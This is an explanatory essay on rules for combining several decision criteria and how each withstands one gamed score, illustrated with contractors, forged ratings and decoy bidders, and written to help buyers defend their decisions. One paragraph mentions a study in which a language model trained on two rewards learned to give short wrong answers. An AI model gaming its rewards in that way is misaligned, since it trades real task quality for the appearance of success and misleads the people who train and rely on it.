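# Lexicographic and geometric rules for combining several objectives, and how each stands up to one gamed signal

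## Several criteria, one decision, and what it means to game a signal

Multi-criteria decision analysis studies choices in which several things matter and the options rank differently on them. A household choosing a toaster wants a low price and even toasting, and a ministry choosing a road scheme wants shorter journeys, less noise and a lower cost. The usual starting point is a table with a row for each *option* the decision-maker could choose and a column for each *criterion*, a respect in which one option can be better or worse than another. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, which works through the toaster case, calls this table a performance matrix. It also describes a common way to fill in the table, which is to score every option on every criterion from 0 to 100, with 0 for the least preferred option, real or hypothetical, and 100 for the most preferred.

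Each cell then holds an option's recorded score on one criterion, called a *signal* because it can differ from the truth. A safety score may summarise five years of accident reports, while the buyer cares whether anybody will get hurt on the next job. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998), a survey of the field's methods, defines each entry as the option's actual value on the criterion. That definition is harmless as long as nobody has a reason to tamper with the entry, but people who want a contract, a job or a loan do.

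Two more ingredients turn the table into a decision. A *weight* is a number attached to a criterion; in the British manual it expresses how much a move from the bottom of that criterion's scale to the top is worth, compared with the same move on the other criteria. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the signals into a ranking or a choice. Three such rules behave very differently when a score is false:

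- The weighted sum multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results.
- Lexicographic ordering compares the options on the most important criterion and moves to the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.
- Geometric aggregation raises each signal to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. When the weights add up to one, the outcome is the weighted geometric mean.

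The weighted sum and geometric aggregation are both *scalarisations*: they reduce each option to one number and choose the option with the highest number. Lexicographic ordering can rank options without reducing them to one number.

Even with honest data and unchanged weights, the choice of rule can determine which alternative wins. Triantaphyllou and colleagues apply the weighted sum and the weighted product to the same table of three alternatives and four criteria. The alternative that ranks first under the weighted product ranks last under the weighted sum, with 21.50 points against 22.00 for each of the other two. (The printed text gives one of those two scores as 20.00, but its row adds up to 22.00.)

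### Three contractors

Suppose a housing association has a fixed-price repair job and three contractors willing to take it. It scores them from 0 to 100 on safety record, work quality and customer rating, and considers the criteria important in that order. For the two scalarisations, it weights the criteria equally, so it can rank the contractors by the plain sum or product of their scores. Dividing the sum by three or taking the cube root of the product wouldn't change the order. Assume for now that every score is accurate.

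| Contractor | Safety record | Work quality | Customer rating | Sum | Product | Lexicographic place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 210 | 324,000 | 1st |
| B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 220 | 392,000 | 3rd |
| C | 85 | 40 | 50 | 175 | 170,000 | 2nd |

The sum and the product both pick B. The lexicographic rule picks A because its safety score of 90 is the highest, with no tie, so work quality and customer rating don't affect the choice. The same rule ranks C ahead of B, although C is far behind B on both of the other criteria. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd has an objection to lexicographic ordering. The sum is open to a different objection, that a contractor with a weaker safety record should never win because of a high customer rating.

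Real tenders are more complex than this example, but they also use formulas. In the procurement auctions that *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) analyses, the buyer announces a scoring rule before sellers submit a price and a quality, and the highest score wins. Some of the rules in use are additive and subtract the price from a value placed on quality. Others are multiplicative and either divide price by quality or multiply the price by the distance between the offered quality and a benchmark.

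One comparison in the table needs no rule. A beats C on safety (90 to 85), quality (60 to 40) and rating (60 to 50). An option *dominates* another when it does at least as well on every criterion and strictly better on at least one; economists also call this Pareto dominance. A dominates C, and no other option in the table dominates another. None of the three rules can place C above A on these scores. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the Government Analysis Function's handbook for British civil servants, therefore tells analysts to check for dominance before anyone discusses weights. The result depends on the scores in the table, though. If C's customer rating rises from 50 to 61 for any reason, honest or not, A no longer dominates C and the check no longer rules out C.

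The disagreement over A and B is about *compensation*, where a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. B is 20 points behind A on safety and 30 points ahead on the other two criteria together, and the sum lets the 30 make up for the 20. Geometric aggregation also allows compensation, but a low score gets harder to make up for as it approaches zero. Lexicographic ordering allows none. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, most public decisions admit such trade-offs, with possible exceptions where ethical issues are central, and methods that forbid compensation are generally not very good at telling real options apart. That practical complaint is fair, but it assumes the scores are sound. Where a rule allows compensation, false points on a minor criterion can also make up for a true shortfall on a major one.

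### Gaming

*Gaming a signal* means changing it without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which models the contest between someone who designs a test and the people who face it, uses a narrower definition that covers only methods that bring an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. Under that definition, a contractor who sends the satisfaction survey only to its happiest customers is gaming, but one who deletes accidents from its log is not. The broader sense is more useful here because an aggregation rule receives the same number whichever kind of method produced it.

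Distinguishing gaming from improvement is harder. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates them by how a person's response to the rule affects the underlying quality. A response that changes the prediction but not the quality is gaming, and one that also raises the quality is improvement. In the paper's example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. Whether this is gaming depends on the direction of cause and effect. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has caused improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise only the signal.

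Their formal version compares the population's average true quality before and after people adapt to the rule. If the average rises, the rule creates an incentive for improvement; otherwise, it creates an incentive for gaming. They also show that a rule can reward a symptom of quality and still produce improvement, provided the easiest way to raise the symptom is to improve the quality itself. A housing association that scores contractors on complaints could get better work from them if doing the job properly costs less than talking customers out of complaining.

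The simplest case to analyse is *single-signal gaming*, in which one signal changes while the other signals and all the truths stay the same. It is also realistic, since different criteria often rest on different sources. If an inspector produces the safety score, a surveyor the quality score and a website the customer rating, a contractor who can manipulate the website may be unable to influence the inspector.

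The natural benchmark for damage is the choice the same rule would have made on the true scores, which is B for the sum and A for the lexicographic rule. This separates the question of whether a rule has the right priorities from the question of how easy it is to game. For example, the lexicographic rule could have the wrong priorities and still be hard to game.

A can game the decision by raising its own score or by lowering B's, for instance with a batch of fake one-star reviews. Under the sum, B leads by 10 points, so A gets ahead by adding more than 10 to any one of its own signals that has the room, or by taking more than 10 off any one of B's. Some scoring formulas let a rival lower the others' scores without changing anything in their files. Under the ratio rule for prices in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026), a seller's price score depends on how its bid compares with the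 lowest bid, so one very low offer pulls down the price scores of all the other sellers.

A bounded scale, such as 0 to 100, limits how much a gamed signal can raise the total. C is 45 points behind B under the sum and already has 85 for safety, so it would need a safety score of 130 to draw level. It therefore cannot win the sum by gaming safety alone. If the criterion had no upper limit, as with the number of accident-free days or positive reviews, C could win a weighted sum by inflating that criterion far enough.

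All of this describes falsification, a one-off change to a number. In a slower kind of gaming, the scored party works honestly within the rules but puts its effort into whichever signal is easiest to raise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), on training language models to satisfy a checklist, gives a medical example in which a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same credit as a reminder to stay hydrated, although only the decision takes clinical reasoning. In experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a model that earned one reward for correct mathematics and another for short answers learned to give short wrong ones. Unlike falsification, steering effort can also change the other signals and the quality they are meant to measure. A contractor who moves money from site supervision to customer hospitality raises one signal,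 lets others slip, and does worse work overall. Single-signal gaming as defined above only approximates this.

### The flip point

One way to measure how much gaming a rule withstands is the *flip point*, the value that one signal must reach, with all the others fixed, for the decision to change. Under the sum, A has 150 points from safety and quality, and B has 220 in all, so the flip point for A's customer rating is 70. At 70 the two contractors tie, and any higher rating gives A the job. The flip point depends on the rule, the contractor and the signal.

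Government analysts already use a similar calculation. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, instructs them, at a minimum, to run an ordinary sensitivity analysis and calculate *switching values* for the preferred option. A switching value can be the level of a key variable at which another shortlisted option becomes more attractive. The arithmetic is the same, but the Green Book applies it to assumptions that may turn out wrong, so the follow-up question is whether the switching value is likely. With gaming, the question is whether somebody can reach the flip point with little effort. A may be quite unlikely to earn a rating of 70 honestly, yet somebody might produce that rating with an afternoon of writing reviews.

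Another common check tests how sensitive a ranking is to the weights. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) ranks 85 retired coal sites in the United States and computes, for each of the 3,570 pairs of sites, the smallest percentage change in a criterion's weight that would reverse their order. For the contractors, a check of this kind shows that A overtakes B under the sum once safety counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other criteria. This is useful to a housing association unsure of its own priorities, but it doesn't test the effect of gaming, because the contractors can influence only the scores and the association sets the weights.

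Another check is to vary the scores at random. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) multiplies each score by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the leading option stays in front. On the contractors, this would put A ahead of B under the sum in about one trial in six, so the buyer would learn that the race is close, but not which signal a dishonest A should attack. The trials change each score by at most a tenth, so a customer rating of 60 never rises above 66, and none of them includes the attack described above, which raises that one rating above 70.

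The flip point has a further advantage when the aim is to compare rules. B's lead over A is 10 under the sum and 68,000 under the product, and there is no sensible way to say which lead is bigger. The flip point is in the units of the signal itself, so the question "how high must A's customer rating go?" has comparable answers under every rule, including lexicographic ordering, which has no total score at all. (There the answer for C's customer rating is that no value will do.)

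The measure is still partial. It leaves out how hard a signal is to move, and one point on an audited safety record may be harder to gain than thirty on a website. It also leaves out how bad the wrong decision is. On the true scores, giving the job to A when the sum would have chosen B loses 10 points, and giving it to C loses 45. Finally, it gives only the smallest change a cheat needs. The actual change will often be larger, because a contractor who has not seen the other scores does not know where the flip point lies and has good reason to overshoot.

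Two situations fall outside it. One is gaming several signals together. If A raises its quality score from 60 to 66 and its customer rating from 60 to 65, its sum is 221 and it beats B, although both signals stay below 70, the flip point for either of them alone. A buyer who watches only for a large jump in one signal will miss this.

The other is a signal that was a poor measure from the start. A firm that has only ever painted interiors may have a spotless safety record that reveals very little about how it would run a demolition, even though nobody has gamed the record. This problem is usually discussed under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant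 with four versions of the law. In the adversarial version, the one a flip point is relevant to, somebody deliberately games the measure. In the regressional version, the measure and the goal differ somewhat. In the extremal version, they diverge at extreme values. In the causal version, they are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the measure may do nothing for the goal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional version is apparently the easiest to beat, since a decision-maker who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly. Combining several measures may also help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests looking for aggregation rules that would make a combined measure more robust, partly because averaging reduces variance, but notes that its analysis leaves out malicious players. This omission matters because averaging relies on errors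 pointing in different directions and partly canceling, and a contractor who forges a score chooses the direction of the error.

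## Units, zero points and what each rule needs from the numbers

The contractors' scores all run from 0 to 100, but they may be different kinds of number. The safety score might come from counting accidents, the quality score from a surveyor who ranks jobs, and the customer rating from stars on a website. Adding or multiplying these scores requires assumptions that the surveyor and the website never established, and these assumptions differ from rule to rule.

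### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts them by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the values means anything. His example is the hardness of minerals. Any strictly increasing change is allowed, so grades of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 10 and 500.

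On an *interval scale*, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are familiar examples, and a formula of the form *ax* + *b* (with *a* positive) converts one into the other. Ratios of values are not meaningful because they depend on where the zero is. For example, 20°C and 10°C have a ratio of 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

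On a *ratio scale*, zero means none of the quantity, as with length or weight. The only change allowed is multiplication by a positive constant, as in going from feet to inches, so a ratio such as "twice as long" holds in any unit.

Stevens wrote that averaging ordinal scores is, strictly speaking, illegitimate but often gives fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. That tolerance is reasonable for a psychologist studying test scores but riskier in a tender, where a bidder may profit from the choice of numbers.

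Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of this sort. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) apply this test to decisions based on an index in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*. Applying it to the three rules means finding which changes of scale leave each rule's ranking unchanged.

### What each rule survives

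Lexicographic ordering compares scores only within the same criterion. A strictly increasing change keeps the larger score larger and equal scores equal, so every comparison gives the same result, even if each criterion is changed differently. For example, squaring the safety scores gives A 8,100, C 7,225 and B 4,900, which keeps them in the same order. A change that isn't strictly increasing can turn different scores into ties. If the inspector replaces the safety scores with grades and calls everything from 70 upwards "good", all three contractors tie on safety and B wins on work quality.

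The product rule scores an option with signals *x*₁, *x*₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … as *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × …. Changing the unit of the first signal turns *x*₁ into *ax*₁ and multiplies every option's score by *a*^*w*₁, so the order stays the same. If the association marks safety out of 200, A scores 648,000 and B scores 784,000, and B leads by the same ratio as before. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists this robustness among the reasons for moving an index from the arithmetic to the geometric average, as the Human Development Index did.

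Shifting the zero point does affect the product. Adding *b* points to everybody's safety score changes the gap between A's product and B's, because each product rises by *b* times the product of the other two scores, which is 3,600*b* for A and 5,600*b* for B.

By contrast, the sum's ranking stays the same when a signal's zero point moves but can change when its unit does. The score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, so adding *b* to every candidate's first signal adds *w*₁*b* to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing that signal's unit turns *w*₁*x*₁ into *w*₁*ax*₁, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight by *a*. With safety scored out of 200, A has 300 points and B has 290, so A gets the job. A change of unit is certain to preserve the ranking only if it multiplies every signal by the same factor.

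| Change of scale | Weighted sum | Product | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one signal's zero | Same ranking | Ranking can change | Same ranking |
| Change one signal's unit | Ranking can change | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Change all units by the same factor | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Square one signal | Ranking can change | Ranking can change | Same ranking |

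Squaring safety doubles its weight in the product, and that is enough to put A ahead of B, by 29.2 million to 27.4 million.

Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* illustrates the unit problem with Dutch pollution data. Between 1980 and 1985, acidifying sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. If phosphorus is measured in a unit a tenth of the size, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit.

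The sum can keep the same ranking when the units change, provided the weights change with them. An association that starts marking safety out of 200 instead of 100 can halve the safety weight and get its old ranking back. But this means that the instruction "safety counts for a third" is incomplete without the units of each score. With the product, a weight of a third means the same thing in any unit.

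### Why so few rules qualify

The derivations also work in reverse. If a ranking must stay the same under a certain kind of change to the numbers, very few rules remain. The theorems come from social choice theory, where each column of the table is a person and each entry is that person's welfare. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that the same theory applies to decisions with several objectives, with criteria in place of people.

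d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule must rank options by a weighted sum of their scores if it meets three conditions. The ranking must stay the same when a separate constant is added to each column, an option with higher scores in every column must always win, and the ranking must be continuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the scores cannot reverse a strict preference.

Taking logarithms extends this result to the product. The logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of logarithms, and changing a signal's unit only adds a constant to its logarithm. So when the signals are positive, a ranking that stays the same under separate changes of unit has to come from a weighted product. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) works out which indices are admissible for which kinds of environmental data. For quantities such as pollutant loads, which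 have a true zero but no common unit, the admissible index is the geometric mean.

Suppose the ranking must stay the same under both a separate shift and a separate change of unit in every column. The shifts force a weighted sum wherever the sums differ. But if two criteria both carry weight, stretching the unit of one will reverse some comparison, just as marking safety out of 200 moved the job from B to A, so only one criterion can carry any weight. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this a weak dictatorship, since a higher score on that criterion always wins. Repeating the argument for options that tie on it, a step they credit to Luce and Raiffa, leads to a lexicographic ordering. Signals that are only ordinal also lead to a lexicographic ordering.

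The proof also assumes that the rule handles any table of scores and that the order of two options depends only on their own scores. It uses a 1980 theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts, which shows that, ties aside, a rule of this kind ranks options by their scores alone. Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, found a counter-example to the original statement and made what he calls a minor correction.

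This result is a problem for anyone who wants to combine loosely measured signals. Welsch's example is a water-quality index that mixes temperature (interval scale) with pollutant loads (ratio scale). Any such index is meaningful only if one of the two alone determines it.

The theorem should worry the housing association less than it first appears, because it assumes that nobody can say how a point of safety compares with a point of quality. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that are not yet available, and argues that methods exist to estimate the latter. The association can ask its tenants how much workmanship they would give up for a safer site. Once it has an answer it trusts, the units are no longer independent and a weighted sum is legitimate again. If it makes up an answer instead,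 the ranking will depend on that made-up trade-off.

### The moving zero

Suppose the association's inspector never gives a safety score below 60, and a member of the panel proposes subtracting 60 from every safety score. The contractors' scores become 30 for A, 10 for B and 25 for C.

| Contractor | Sum, safety from 0 | Sum, safety from 60 | Product, safety from 0 | Product, safety from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
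| A | 210 | 150 | 324,000 | 108,000 |
| B | 220 | 160 | 392,000 | 56,000 |
| C | 175 | 115 | 170,000 | 50,000 |

Under the sum, B still leads A by 10, and the lexicographic order is still A, C, B. Under the product, the job moves from B to A, although no contractor's record has changed. The product depends on ratios, and B's safety score has fallen from 78% of A's to a third of it. A wins with any zero between 34 and B's own score of 70, and B wins with any zero below 34. Whoever sets the zero can therefore choose the winner, so the product rule needs a scale whose zero is not arbitrary.

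Many everyday scores have no natural zero. The common 0-to-100 method, which gives 0 to the least preferred option, produces an interval scale at best, which is enough for a sum. Star ratings from one to five have no natural zero either. Multiplying by 20 turns two and four stars into 40 and 80, while stretching the range from one to five over 0 to 100 turns them into 25 and 75. Four stars are worth twice as much as two in the first conversion and three times as much in the second.

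*Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) makes the clearest case for the product in this literature, but it runs into the same difficulty. Tofallis states that multiplying requires ratio scales, then ranks 83 British business schools by multiplying four raw measures, including student satisfaction on a five-point scale. His ranking differs from the published one by less than one place on average, so little harm resulted in this case. Still, the claim that raw multiplication involves no arbitrary steps is too strong when the survey's zero is arbitrary.

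For subjective criteria he suggests magnitude estimation as a remedy. The judge gives the best option 100 and scores the others so that 50 means half as good and 0 means the quality is absent. These scores are meant as ratios, though people may not be able to judge "half as good".

Criteria on which less is better need the same care. Subtracting 5 accidents from 100 to get a score of 95 moves the zero to 100 accidents. That is fine for a sum, but for a product Tofallis divides by the unwanted quantity instead.

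### Normalisation and the decoy bidder

People who know that quantities in different units can't be added usually *normalise* first, rescaling each column to a common range. Tofallis compares four ways of doing this: dividing by the largest value, dividing by the column total, min-max scaling (which sends the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1), and z-scores (distance from the mean in standard deviations). When he applies them to the same six applicants with the same weights, one applicant comes second under two of the methods and last under the other two.

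Each normalisation method sets its own exchange rate between the criteria, so the choice of method can change the winner. In a two-candidate example from Tofallis, a year of experience is worth about $1,700 after dividing by the largest value and $1,360 after dividing by the total, and the two methods pick different winners. The publishers of a business-school ranking told Tofallis that they had cut the weight on satisfaction because the scores were so close together that tiny differences moved schools a long way after standardising.

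Min-max scaling, which is very common, converts each value *x* to (*x* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). Among the three contractors, A scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5, B scores 0, 1 and 1, and C scores 0.75, 0 and 0. A and B now tie at 2.0, whereas B led on the raw sum. Because the lowest and highest values come from the bidders, a new bidder can change everyone's scores even if it has no chance of winning.

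| Who bids (scores for safety, quality, rating) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.00 | 2.00 | Tie |
| A, B, C and a bidder with 60, 40, 50 | 2.00 | 2.33 | B |
| A, B, C and a bidder with 70, 0, 50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | A |

Both newcomers come last with a score of zero. The one with 60 for safety widens the safety range from 20 points to 30, so A's 20-point lead on safety counts for 0.67 instead of 1. The one with 0 for quality widens the quality range from 40 points to 80, which halves B's lead there. A bidder can easily exploit this by having a friend enter a bid that scores very badly on the criterion where a rival leads. This takes some paperwork, and every score can be true, so a buyer who checks each signal for forgery will find nothing.

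It also happens by accident. Tofallis reports a case with five candidates in which scaling by the largest value ranks A above B and B above C. Removing the two weakest candidates to make a shortlist and scaling again changes the order to C, B, A. Multiplying the raw figures gives C, B, A before and after the removal.

Neither decoy changes the order of A and B under the raw product, the lexicographic rule, or the raw sum on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, because these rules compare A and B using only their own scores. The problem comes from letting the set of bidders define the scale, because the order of two options then no longer depends only on their own scores.

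Multiplying after min-max scaling is worse still. The scaling turns the lowest score on each criterion into zero, so B's respectable 70 for safety becomes zero, and so does its product. A wins with 0.25. If the bidder with 60, 40 and 50 is added, B's safety score and product both rise to 0.33, and B wins. Without the scaling, adding this decoy would not change B's product or A's.

Dividing an objective's scores by their largest value or their total only changes the unit, so it doesn't affect how a product ranks the options. In *Aggregation in the analytic hierarchy process*, Krejčí and Stoklasa (2018) similarly conclude that, for a method that derives scores from pairwise comparisons, the ranking depends on the normalisation under the weighted arithmetic mean but not under the weighted geometric mean.

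The practical remedy for the sum is to fix the ends of each scale before any bids arrive, using outside values such as a legal minimum and a target. Welsch notes that this removes the dependence on the data, but that the choice of reference values is always somewhat arbitrary. It is still a large improvement, because bids cannot change values chosen in advance.

### Before applying any rule

1. Write down what a score of 0 means for each signal, and what one more point means. If only the order means anything, neither adding nor multiplying is safe.
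2. Make every signal point the same way, by subtraction if the scores will go into a sum and by division if they will go into a product.
3. Fix the ends of each scale before seeing the options, and don't let the best and worst bidder define them.
4. Set the weights for a sum after the scales, as exchange rates ("one point of safety is worth two of quality"), and reset them whenever a unit changes.
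5. Keep min-max scaling and z-scores away from a product.
6. Rerun the decision without the weakest option, and again with a different unit or zero wherever the scale allows one. If the winner changes, repair the scores before arguing about the rule.

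## The weighted sum and how one inflated signal wins it

Once the housing association has an exchange rate it trusts between its criteria, it can add the scores. An option with signals *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ gets the total

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

and the option with the highest total wins. Triantaphyllou and colleagues call this the earliest and probably the most widely used method in the field. Part of the reason is that a losing bidder can check the result with a pocket calculator.

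A weighted sum trades one objective against another at the same rate everywhere on the scale. If one point of safety is worth two points of quality, that holds whether the contractor's safety score is 20 or 90.

A weighted sum assumes that equal gains on a criterion are worth the same anywhere on its scale, which is a strong assumption. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues give the example of a student choosing a used sports car partly by its time over a kilometre from a standing start. He wants a time close to 28 seconds and has little interest in anything slower than 29, so going from 29 seconds to 28.3 is worth much more to him than going from 29.6 to 29. A weighted sum of the raw times values the two gains almost equally. The usual fix is to recode each criterion before adding. In the book's example, going from 30 seconds to 29 earns 30 points, and going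 from 29 to 28 earns 60.

The sum also assumes that the criteria don't interact, so changing a score that two options share on one criterion must not change which option is better. Choosing a meal with wine breaks this condition, because whether red or white is better depends on whether the dish is meat or fish. Given these conditions, Bouyssou and colleagues recommend the weighted sum only for a "quick and rough draft" of an evaluation.

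### The case for adding

Even without any of those conditions, a weighted sum with only positive weights at least never selects a dominated option, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes.

A stronger argument for adding comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Expected utility is a weighted sum, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) writes as each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes. So if the columns of the table are possible futures, such as a dry winter and a wet one, and the weights are their probabilities, adding is the correct rule under that theory.

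The contractors' criteria all matter at once, so they need a different argument, which the economist John Harsanyi supplied in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does a planner acting for the group. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem says that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

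*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Pareto indifference means that the planner's valuation of a lottery depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their two lists, and because the planner also follows expected utility, it averages the planner's two valuations as well. The planner's valuation, as a function of the list, therefore always turns averages into averages. Such a function has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

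*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to combining objectives, with one preference per objective instead of one per person, and notes that the theorem fails if the preferences rest on different subjective probabilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that slightly violates the unanimity condition is still close to a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that, in one version of the theorem, equal weights cannot follow unless the scale of each utility already has an independent meaning.

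How much of this carries over to the housing association depends on whether its scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. One test is whether the association would be just as happy with a guaranteed quality score of 70 as with a coin toss between 60 and 80. If it prefers the guaranteed 70, the raw score isn't a utility, and the theorem doesn't support adding it. The theorem also concerns what each option is really worth on each criterion, so it doesn't justify adding a forged customer rating.

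### Options that no weights can choose

Suppose a fourth contractor, D, bids for the repair job.

| | Safety record | Work quality | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Average of A and B | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 78 | 68 | 64 |

Neither A nor B dominates D, which has better workmanship than A and a better safety record than B. An association that dislikes weak spots could sensibly hire D. But D is below the average of A and B on every criterion, so with any positive weights its total is below the average of their totals, and at least one of them beats it. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term *unsupported* for such an option, meaning that it is undominated but no weighted sum selects it.

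The problem goes away when the options form a convex set, which roughly means that for any blend of two options, some available option is at least as good on every objective. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* reports a theorem that every undominated option in such a set wins under some set of weights, though perhaps only in a tie. But contractors can't be blended, and neither can most other options on a shortlist.

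Whether the sum is wrong to reject D again depends on whether the scores are utilities. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of 80, 70 and 65, which beat D on every objective. If the scores are utilities, a decision-maker who accepts Harsanyi's conditions should prefer the coin toss to D, and must therefore prefer at least one of A and B to D, so the sum is right to reject D. If the association would still rather have D than the coin toss, it attaches extra value to avoiding low scores, and the remedy is to recode the scores so that points near the bottom count for more. No change of weights can make D win, but with equal weights, forging its customer rating from 64 up to 75 is enough.

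### The flip point

Go back to the original three contractors and let C cheat. Write *S*_B for the leader's total and *S*_C for C's. Raising C's signal on criterion *i* by *d* points adds *w*ᵢ*d* to its total and changes nothing else. C therefore overtakes B when *w*ᵢ*d* is greater than *S*_B − *S*_C, which means

*d* > (*S*_B − *S*_C) ÷ *w*ᵢ

To win by gaming one signal, C must raise it by more than the gap in total score divided by that signal's weight, whatever the signal's current level. With weights of 1, the gap is 220 − 175 = 45, so C wins by raising its quality score from 40 to above 85 or its customer rating from 50 to above 95. It can't win by inflating safety, because it would need a score above 130. Weights of one third give the same results, because the gap shrinks to 15 and 15 ÷ ⅓ = 45.

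With a forged rating of 96, C totals 221 and gets the job, although the surveyor gave it the lowest workmanship score of the three, half of B's.

The level of the signal does matter if the buyer has recoded the scores. On the student's recoded scale, taking a second off the logged time of a 29-second car raises the score twice as much as taking a second off that of a 30-second car, so a forger gains most where the curve is steep.

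Software for sensitivity analysis often reports the flip point as a proportional change. *wsm.tau* (2021), the documentation of a function based on work by Triantaphyllou and Alfonso Sánchez, divides the gap by the weight and then by the current score. By this measure, C needs a 90% rise in its rating or a 112.5% rise in its quality score. This is reasonable for measurement error that grows with the score, but misleading for forgery, since typing 96 into a form is no harder for a firm that started at 40 than for one that started at 50. A cheat would instead compare signals by the effort or money each extra point takes, divided by the signal's weight, and the same comparison steers honest effort.

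C exploits compensation, which *Geometric compromise programming* (Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues, 2023) defines as strong criteria making up for weak ones and treats as a matter of degree. The paper's method measures how far each option falls short of an ideal one, with a parameter *p* that controls how the shortfalls combine. At *p* = 1 the shortfalls add up, so the ranking is that of a weighted sum and compensation is at its maximum. At *p* = ∞ only the largest shortfall counts and there is no compensation.

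If the ideal contractor scores 100 on everything, the largest shortfalls are 40 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C. C's largest shortfall is in workmanship, so forging a perfect customer rating leaves it at 60. Under the weighted sum, the same forgery wins C the job. The sum has the same weakness when developers use it to train a language model on several rewards.

### Cutting the weight of a suspect signal

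One defence is to give less weight to the signal that is easiest to fake. Suppose the association keeps a weight of 1 on safety and quality and lowers the weight on customer rating. The table shows the score each cheat would have to exceed to beat B.

| Weight on rating | C, gaming rating | C, gaming quality | A, gaming rating | A, gaming quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
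| 0.1 | 320 | 67 | 70 | 61 |

The association hopes for the result in the column for C's rating. B leads C by 25 points on safety and quality together, so C needs a rating of 70 + 25 ÷ *w* to draw level, where 70 is B's rating and *w* is the weight on rating. Ratings stop at 100, so C cannot beat B by inflating its rating if the weight is five sixths or less.

On an unbounded scale, only a weight of zero makes this attack impossible, and the signal then has no effect on the choice. With any positive weight, the inflation needed to win grows as the weight falls but stays finite. Suppose the association counted positive reviews instead of scoring customer satisfaction from 0 to 100, with the same figures of 70 for B and 50 for C. At a weight of 0.1, C would need 271 extra reviews. If a fake review costs a pound, C would spend £271, a small sum for a repair contract.

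The column for A's rating shows that lowering a signal's weight can also leave the score needed to overtake a rival unchanged. A and B both have 150 points from safety and quality, so B leads only because of its customer rating. A overtakes B with a rating just over 70, however little the rating counts.

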